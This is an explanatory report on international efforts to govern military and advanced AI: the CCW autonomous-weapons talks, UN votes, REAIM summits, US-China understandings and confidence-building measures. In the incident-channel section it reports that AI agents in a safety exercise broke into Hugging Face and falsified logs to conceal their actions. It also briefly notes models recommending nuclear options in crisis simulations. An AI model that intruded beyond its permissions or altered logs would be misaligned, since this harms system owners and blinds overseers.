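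Inspectors might gain more from AI than negotiators would. Bin Nasser describes software that searches satellite images for suspicious activity, compares a state's declarations with other data, and maps the networks through which smugglers obtain forbidden materials. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are exploring how AI could support their work. Most of these tools were at an early stage when he wrote, and inspectors had not yet used them.

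The main difficulty is how governments respond when the software raises an alarm. Bin Nasser points out that an AI system might flag possible cheating by a country without giving reasons policymakers can understand. The accused government could then dismiss the finding, and its enemies could treat it as proof.

False alarms would make this worse. Suppose software monitors 1,000 lawful factories and two secret weapons sites, and it flags both secret sites but also 5 per cent of the factories. Although it would be right about 95 per cent of the factories, 50 of its 52 alarms would be false. It could still be very useful, because visiting 52 sites takes far less work than visiting 1,002. But inspectors would have to treat each alarm as a reason to look, and governments would have to avoid announcing it as a violation.

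The parties would also need to trust whoever built the software. Iran would probably reject a system from an American or Israeli company, and Israel would have similar doubts about one from Iran. An international agency could run the system and let each government test it on sites whose contents everyone already knew. Some suspicion would remain, since a state might learn from the tests how to hide things from the software.

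#### What bin Nasser recommends

Bin Nasser does not want AI added to the zone negotiations, which are already difficult enough. If governments in the region want to discuss AI, he recommends a separate process that could inform the zone talks. He thinks even that is probably premature, because the rest of the world is still trying to understand how AI will affect security. His advice on the treaty is sensible, but a separate process might run into the same obstacle if it had to wait for Israel. It would be easier to start with the states that are willing to take part.

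One of his modest practical recommendations is that governments write national strategies for AI, including its military uses. Writing one would force ministries to agree on what they wanted, and publishing it could reassure neighbours, depending on its contents. A promise to lead the region in AI might alarm them, while a statement of which decisions soldiers must always make would be more likely to calm them.

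Bin Nasser also recommends training officials and experts before any negotiations begin. Many governments know much less about AI than the companies they would have to regulate. In earlier programmes, people who used satellite images to map land learned that they could use the same skills to check for weapons. Specialists also prepared the technical side of the nuclear test-ban treaty before governments were ready to conclude it. But he warns against expecting too much from training, because it does not restrain anyone and some of the same knowledge could help a country build military AI.

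### What could hostile neighbours agree on now?

Two neighbours that do not trust each other can still both want to avoid a war. Bin Nasser gives an example of how AI might cause one. Pilots sometimes fly close to another country's forces as a warning, and experienced officers learn to recognise the gesture. An AI system might mistake the same flight for the start of an attack and launch a response.

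Confidence-building measures could reduce this danger. India and Pakistan are a good test case because they already have several. The package below combines bin Nasser's idea of publishing strategies with the code of conduct that Lamberth and Scharre suggest for uncrewed ships, and adapts both to drones on a land border. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Exchange statements.** Each government tells the other which military decisions its people must make. The list includes any attack across the border and any use of nuclear weapons.
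2. **Name contacts.** Each army puts an officer in charge of drone incidents at all hours and connects that officer to the existing military hotline.
3. **Announce exercises.** Each side gives 15 days' notice before it flies more than 100 military drones within 50 kilometres of the border.
4. **Keep a distance.** In peacetime, armed drones stay at least 10 kilometres from the border. A 1991 agreement already sets that distance for combat aircraft. A drone that loses contact with its operator turns back or lands.
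5. **Report accidents.** If a drone crosses the border by mistake, its owner calls within 30 minutes and says where it is, whether it is armed and whether anyone controls it. The other side may shoot it down, but waits for the call before any wider response, unless it is under attack.
6. **Review incidents.** Officers meet twice a year to discuss what happened. They compare flight records and do not have to reveal their software.

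Suppose an Indian drone loses its signal at night and drifts into Pakistan. Pakistani software identifies it as the first aircraft in a larger attack and recommends striking the base it came from. Under the package, the duty officer knows that India has not announced an exercise and expects a call if the flight is an accident. India calls, radar shows no other aircraft, and Pakistan shoots down the drone without attacking the base. The two armies can discuss the incident at their next meeting.

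India could lie and describe a real attack as an accident, but an attack with one drone would achieve little, and the lie would be much harder to believe if there were fifty. Smugglers pose a more routine problem because they already fly small drones across this border. Neither army could call about every smuggler's drone, so the reporting rule would have to cover only military drones, and each side would sometimes doubt the other's denials.

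Step four would not last in a war, because no army would accept a rule that let the enemy turn its drones around by jamming them. The package would therefore work only in peacetime and the early part of a crisis, when mistakes are most likely to start a war that both sides could still avoid. Like the existing India-Pakistan agreements, it would not weaken India against China.

Europe's experience shows the limits of relying on notification alone. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops, and to answer questions about unusual military activity. In February 2022 Ukraine used these rules to ask Russia about the forces near its border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded later that month. The silence was informative, but the rules could not restrain a government that had decided to attack.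 A troop threshold would also miss a large drone exercise run by a few hundred people.

The same approach could work at sea in Southeast Asia, where ASEAN's defence ministers already meet regularly with those of eight other countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States. They could write rules for encounters between uncrewed ships, and could start at a conference on maritime security and emerging technologies that the Philippines and India plan to hold in 2027. China's commitment is doubtful, however. It sent only its defence attaché in Manila to the October 2026 meeting, the lowest-ranking representative it had ever sent, according to Daily Tribune's *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (2026).

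## What is the case for global arrangements, and what have they achieved?

Global rules could close gaps that regional ones leave open, but by December 2026 no global agreement limited military AI or the training of advanced AI. Talks on autonomous weapons had gone furthest. Negotiators had listed points that an agreement might contain and planned to spend two more years writing it, but they had not decided whether it would be legally binding. Most governments wanted a binding treaty, while Russia and the United States did not.

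### Why agree worldwide?

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for making rules above the national level. AI's effects cross borders, and the companies that develop it work in many countries. They note that governments can respond regionally, as the European Union has, but expect demands for global rules to persist because the effects also spread between regions and the main developers are in different parts of the world.

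Tallberg and colleagues also describe a possible race to the bottom. A state with looser rules may develop military AI faster, which gives its rivals a reason to loosen theirs. They suggest that common rules could be in everybody's interest, because no state would fall behind by being careful if all of them accepted the same limits. That holds only for governments that prefer equal restraint to a chance of winning. A government that expects to lead, or to cheat without being caught, may prefer to compete.

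The arms trade provides a more practical argument for global rules. Turkey's TB2 drone has buyers on several continents. Under regional arrangements, each region of buyers would have to write its own limits on what such drones could do, and the manufacturer could still sell to everyone else. A worldwide rule could bind the exporter as well as the buyers. ICRC (2026) adds that binding rules would promote shared standards and save developers from costly redesigns. Without shared standards, a company selling targeting software in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia might face three definitions of human control.

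Worldwide talks also include countries that would have little say in a deal among the leading powers. More than 60 UN members are not parties to the CCW, so they have no vote in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Partly for their benefit, the General Assembly held consultations in New York in May 2025, and at least 96 states took part, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). Many of these countries will never build an advanced autonomous weapon, but somebody may use one on their territory.

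### One central body or many?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) whether the world needs one main organisation for AI. They looked for lessons in older international bodies, such as those for trade and the environment, and found arguments for and against having one.

A central body can have more political power than a collection of small ones. It is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to poor countries that cannot send diplomats to ten sets of meetings. And it can discourage forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them what they want. Where several bodies exist, a government that dislikes strict rules on autonomous weapons can insist on discussing the rules only in a body where it has a veto.

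A large organisation can, however, be slow and hard to reform. World trade talks took much longer as more countries joined them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules put some states off joining, and rules that everyone will accept tend to be weak. A single body has to choose one level of strictness, while several bodies can offer strict rules to willing states and weaker ones to the rest. Even forum shopping can be useful, as when opponents of landmines got their treaty by leaving a forum where talks had stalled.

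Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having none. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and wanted researchers to watch whether the separate bodies began to coordinate or failed.

Tallberg and colleagues found much the same fragmentation three years later. They call this a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no clear centre. International organisations started 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than national governments did, but none had become the main global regulator.

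Later writers have mostly moved away from the choice between one body and many. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divide the work by function. One institution might build scientific agreement about risks, another set standards and check compliance, a third spread access to the technology, and a fourth bring researchers together to work on safety. Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, think that rivalry between states and the poor condition of existing institutions make an ambitious new organisation unlikely. They would strengthen the regime complex instead.

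Relying on several bodies is realistic, but it works better for some tasks than for others. Several bodies can publish research or train officials without interfering with each other. A limit on training advanced AI would need inspectors whose findings every party accepted and a common way to count chips. These are hard to arrange without a central body.

International talks on military AI are already fragmented. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on other military uses of AI. For example, an army may use one program to suggest targets and another to guide the drone that attacks them. Diplomats discuss the drone's guidance under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but mostly discuss the targeting program elsewhere.

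### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and supporters of new rules want to add one on autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, but there is a dispute about whether they also need specific prohibitions.

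The convention has 128 parties, and its consensus rule would make agreement difficult even if nearly all of them supported a text. If each party had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28 per cent. In practice, objections are more predictable because a few military powers raise most of them.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed by consensus before. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, which few armies had come to depend on. Since revising the mines protocol in 1996, however, they have adopted only one new protocol, which deals with clearing up explosives left behind after a war.

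Progress on autonomous weapons is visible mainly in the wording of the mandates given to a group of government experts. In 2021 the parties told the group to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The experts adopted their report by consensus in September 2026.

That report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable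 and explainable. It also covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. But Russia and the United States did accept the final version, which they would not have had to do in a forum they could ignore.

The decision on whether to turn the elements into a treaty fell to the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups wanted a protocol within one year.

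Russia held up the conference on its first day by objecting to the presence of observers such as the EU and campaign groups, which prevented the parties from adopting an agenda (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Delegates had to continue informally. On the Thursday, Russia demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Russia and the United States both opposed a binding treaty, but in different ways. Diplomats accused Russia of bad faith but said the American delegation had looked for a compromise, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports, citing The Guardian.

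By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The UN talks ended with a weaker result. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop it by consensus and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

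Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The experts previously had only to list the elements of an instrument, and now they have to write one. But Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028, or accept it only as a voluntary guideline. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

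The positions of some other military powers are less clear. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3 lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that opposed a new binding law. Head Topics reports that France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain part of the contradiction. China was open to a protocol, according to Antena 3, but a French researcher quoted by The Straits Times describes its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China has little need to be clearer while Russia and the United States are blocking binding rules.

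### What do the General Assembly votes add?

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show how many states support a proposal. In October 2026, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

Support had been at about that level since the first such resolution in 2023 (committee vote in Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023), but the requests became more demanding. The 2024 resolution set up the New York consultations (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its list of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025; full assembly vote in UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

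| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York open to all states |
| Full assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the CCW's list of elements |
| First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The vote totals have stayed steady, but the states voting against have changed. In 2023 they were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. In 2026 they were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained both times. Before voting against the 2026 resolution, the United States had worked less openly to weaken earlier ones. In 2024 it was prominent among the few states that kept a mandate for treaty negotiations out of the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

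Support for a treaty is also weaker than the 163 votes suggest. A government can vote for negotiations while hoping they produce only guidelines, and the resolution does not oblige it to do anything. Campaigners' counts fall as the commitment becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that 130 countries have at some point supported a binding instrument. By September 2026, only 76 had said they were ready to start negotiating one.

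Votes on other military uses of AI follow a similar pattern. In December 2025 the assembly approved informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems passed by a much smaller margin, 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it.

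RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) interprets the vote as nuclear powers rejecting any outside conditions on their arsenals. That may be right, but Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those three, at least, probably objected to the General Assembly demanding it, in a resolution that also looked forward to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

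### Should supporters leave the consensus forum?

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) argued that the CCW would never produce a treaty on autonomous weapons and that supporters should negotiate one elsewhere. It blamed the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines, attempts to exclude campaign groups and, above all, the consensus rule. In March 2022, for example, Russia blocked formal discussions because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, which it attributed to sanctions over Ukraine. Delegates spent two of the five days on the procedural dispute and could meet only informally for the other three.

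The proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and would regulate the rest. States would decide by vote and set a deadline, so the most reluctant government could stay away but not stop the others.

Human Rights Watch names three treaties as models. Canada was frustrated by slow progress on landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so in October 1996 it invited other governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. They finished the text the following September, and 122 states signed it that December. A similar process led by Norway produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly started the talks that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

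All three show that willing states can write a treaty quickly, but they do not show whether it affects unwilling ones. After the CCW failed to start negotiations in 2021, diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use without the countries developing autonomous weapons (Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021)). The nuclear treaty supports their warning, since no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

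The Ottawa landmine treaty is the best evidence that a treaty can influence countries that don't join it. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stocks, according to WGCU. Supporters hope that a treaty on autonomous weapons would put similar pressure on governments that refuse to sign. It could also stop members from buying the weapons, financing them or supplying their parts, which would matter if members included manufacturing countries in Europe or Asia.

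The precedent has weakened, though. In 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Swissinfo mentions that several countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty. They include Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and left because they feared it. Russia had never joined. A global treaty, like a regional cap, can therefore break down when some members have to defend themselves against a state outside it.

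Autonomous weapons may also be harder to give up than landmines were. By the 1990s many officers thought mines were of limited use, while armies now expect a great deal from drones that can attack without a radio signal. An inspector can recognise a mine, but a drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one flown by a pilot on the ground.

Supporters could try to negotiate within the CCW before moving the talks elsewhere. Under Article 8, states can propose a new protocol in writing, and a conference follows if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 or more. States that have not joined the convention could also attend. Seventy parties said in September 2026 that they supported negotiations, so there may already be enough votes to call a conference.

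However, the article also says that such a conference adopts protocols the same way states adopted the convention itself, by consensus. Russia could no longer prevent the negotiations from starting, but it might still be able to block their result.

Whether supporters of a treaty should stay in the CCW or leave depends partly on what the treaty is for. If it is meant to slow competition between Russia, China and the United States, a text without them would achieve little at first, so supporters have good reason to use the two years they have been given. Leaving makes more sense if the aim is to keep autonomous weapons out of most countries' armies and police forces, since the governments concerned are mostly willing to sign. Supporters could also do both by starting to draft a treaty elsewhere while the experts continue in Geneva. The threat of a stronger treaty might make opponents in the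 CCW more flexible, though it did not do so in the landmine negotiations.

### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a less demanding approach with a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military uses of AI and produce voluntary texts that each government may endorse or ignore, so no state can veto them. The United States and China have nevertheless become less involved.

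| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 | No | No |

The figure for A Coruña is RSIS's count three weeks after the summit, and other governments may have endorsed the text since. Fewer than half of the 85 states that attended had endorsed it by then, even though it was voluntary.

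The text itself probably did not cause the decline. The Seoul document called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but REAIM's 2026 text does not mention nuclear weapons, so this weaker text should have been easier for the two powers to accept. RSIS points instead to worsening relations between the United States and China, and between the United States and Europe. It rejects the idea that the UN's work on military AI has replaced the summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

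The 2026 REAIM text asks governments to test military AI before using it, keep records, review its legality and ensure that it supports human judgement rather than replacing it. It also recommends voluntary confidence-building measures, such as sharing national policies, visiting each other's research centres and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis. Rival neighbours could adopt several of these measures without waiting for the United States or China. The text does not limit any weapon, and it omits a proposal by REAIM's own expert commission for a permanent forum where states could continue the discussion.

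Voluntary texts may still change what armies do if defence ministries write them into their purchasing rules and training. RSIS thinks any future summit should concentrate on that instead of producing another document. When it wrote, nobody had said whether there would be another summit.

### Global bodies for civilian AI

Governments have found it easier to create permanent institutions outside the military field. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to report every year on what research shows about AI's risks and benefits. All UN members can discuss the findings at the dialogue, and the assembly planned the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

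The panel and the dialogue are both restricted to non-military AI. The restriction probably helped governments to agree, but it suits advanced AI badly, because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. The panel could assess whether companies are able to control such a model, but not how an air force uses it. Neither body can inspect a data centre or limit what a company trains.

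The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. The treaty is mainly meant to protect human rights and democracy, and it does not cover national defence.

In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. The proposal focused on development, cooperation and common standards. It gave the organisation no role in limiting military AI, although China has separately called for restraint in that field.

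Such an organisation could give poorer countries access to AI that American export controls and prices might otherwise keep from them. It could also make them more dependent on Chinese suppliers, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a body based in Shanghai as the centre of global AI governance. If the United States and its allies stayed out, the organisation would be another small group in the regime complex, despite being proposed as a vehicle for worldwide cooperation.

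## Could a deal between the United States and China, or a small coalition, serve instead?

A deal between the United States and China could achieve much of what a global treaty on advanced AI would, because the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing performance recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. It could do much less about drones in Ukraine, the Gulf or South Asia. By December 2026 Washington and Beijing had reached three understandings related to AI. These concern who makes certain military decisions and how the two governments talk to each other, and none limits what either country may build.

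### Why start with two countries?

Two governments can reach agreement faster than the 128 parties to the CCW. In September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that their countries tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Within about a week, they announced an agreement to set up a channel for this. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, countries took twelve years just to decide to develop an instrument. This comparison overstates the advantage of a two-country deal, because a reporting channel requires much less of a country than a weapons treaty does.

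The leading powers also have more to bargain with than countries such as Costa Rica or Sierra Leone, which have no advanced AI programme to slow. Each leading power could offer to slow its own programme if the other did the same.

The United States and China could also frighten each other into a war that neither wants. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between them in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. It is hard to judge how close they came, but they could reduce this danger without anyone else's consent.

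### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden reached the earliest understanding in November 2024, when they met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, so either country may still use AI to watch for incoming missiles or suggest a response, and a president could order a strike on its advice without breaking the agreement. War on the Rocks points out that both uses could mislead the person who decides. The software might report a launch that had not happened, and in simulated crises some language models, including DeepSeek's, have tended to recommend nuclear options.

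Despite the promise, the United States voted a year later against the UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. Washington may find it easier to accept such a promise from one rival than from a large assembly.

The next understanding came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the title does not limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China confirmed both steps and added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, though their officials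 had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

These steps were hard to reconcile with President Trump's public statements. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China agreed.

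#### How would the incident channel work?

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Such break-ins have already happened elsewhere. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

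Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally disabled an American hospital, the company would have to notice and tell the Chinese government, which would have to decide that the damage was serious enough to report. American officials would then have to believe that it was an accident. A delay at any point could lead them to treat the failure as an attack.

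The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the two countries extended a related system to cyber crises, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But a hotline only works if both sides answer it, and in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

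#### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Before the November trip, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described their agreement on television, and Lawder and Chiacu quote him giving two versions of it. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

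The broad version might require both navies to change ship guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Under the narrow version, a commander could approve an attack in the morning and let thousands of drones choose their own targets for the rest of the day. The narrow version seems more likely, since both armed forces are investing in autonomous weapons.

Chinese accounts are vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control, which does not necessarily refer to weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi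 and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

| Date | What the two sides agreed | Form | Published means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts of the leaders' meeting | None |
| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents | Separate written statements by each government | None |
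| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions, or at least in launching major operations | Bessent's spoken account | None |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work. Compliance would be difficult to check in any case, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer studied a machine's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

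War on the Rocks classes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control, and the same is true of the Shenzhen agreement as described so far. Both could still be worth having. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

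The two governments' other actions may also undermine their promises. In a chapter of the collection that Perry World House commissioned with the RAND Corporation, Karl Mueller argues that when a state's words and actions conflict, we should expect its rivals to believe the actions. Washington tightened its controls on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concluded that the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

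### Are small groups likelier than a treaty?

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had worked at the US National Security Council, argued in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023) that small groups and individual governments were far more likely to set rules for military and intelligence AI than a worldwide regime like the one for nuclear weapons. She gave her reasons in the Lieber Institute's *The Hurdles to International Regulation of AI Tools*. AI seemed a less tangible and less existential threat than nuclear weapons. Unlike the superpowers, the leading AI states did not see themselves as equals, and they kept their AI tools secret.

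Deeks thought cyber operations were a better guide. A binding global agreement with new rules on autonomous weapons would probably need a major crisis first. Close allies could agree on guardrails among themselves, and most expectations would come from individual governments' statements and indictments. The one exception Deeks allowed was that the United States, Russia and China might keep autonomous tools out of a very narrow area such as nuclear command.

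Most of this has held up well. Less than two years later, the United States and China made a promise similar to the one Deeks had described, though without Russia. There is still no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The claim that AI seems less threatening has held up least well. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security.

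Deeks's argument supports a US-Chinese deal less than it may appear to, because most of the small groups it covers consist of like-minded states. Such states can set standards for their own forces, but these do not restrain a rival. Deeks expected like-minded states to deal with rivals through espionage, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions.

#### A cartel of states and companies

In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would include rivals. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy. An inspector who learned enough to tell them apart would also learn military and industrial secrets. They therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about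 a country's tanks and aircraft, but an inspector of general-purpose models might need to see the models' algorithms and training data and how the army uses them.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable. The leading states and companies would agree that AI in weapons must have some feature that civilian AI lacks, such as a digital watermark, separate hardware or an isolated network. Their precedent is rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s their armed forces had put missiles in hardened silos in remote places, while civilian launchers stayed above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

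Companies would have reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standard and might shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. They could also help with the cost of complying.

The rocket example shows a weakness in the plan, because the armed forces already wanted silos to protect their missiles, while a watermark does not protect a drone. Vaynman and Volpe also warn that armies could convert civilian drones to military use within hours. A member of the cartel could mark its official weapons honestly and keep a large stock of unmarked civilian drones for a war. The marks would be more useful for weapons such as crewless warships, which might otherwise pass for cargo vessels. They would make later limits easier to check but not themselves reduce the number of weapons.

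Large companies might also use a cartel to keep out competitors. Roytburg observes that only a few well-funded firms could easily meet the extensive testing rules that Anthropic and OpenAI favour. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. When his team tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's runaway agents, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

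### Would the two rivals keep a deal?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to cooperate. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments care most about survival, a country about to lose the race might attack before its rival succeeded. The winner might also lose control of its own system, or the concentration of power might destroy its democracy. Winning could therefore be worse than an agreement not to race.

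They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on this difference. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both countries at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is above one half.

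If the government values racing alone at 5, because it thinks it could win safely, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 4*p* however much it trusts its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which promises alone will not solve.

Even imperfect inspections could make a deal possible between governments that trust each other very little. In the first case, suppose inspections would expose cheating early enough for the other side to limit the damage, so that holding back while the rival races is worth 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice once *p* passes one third.

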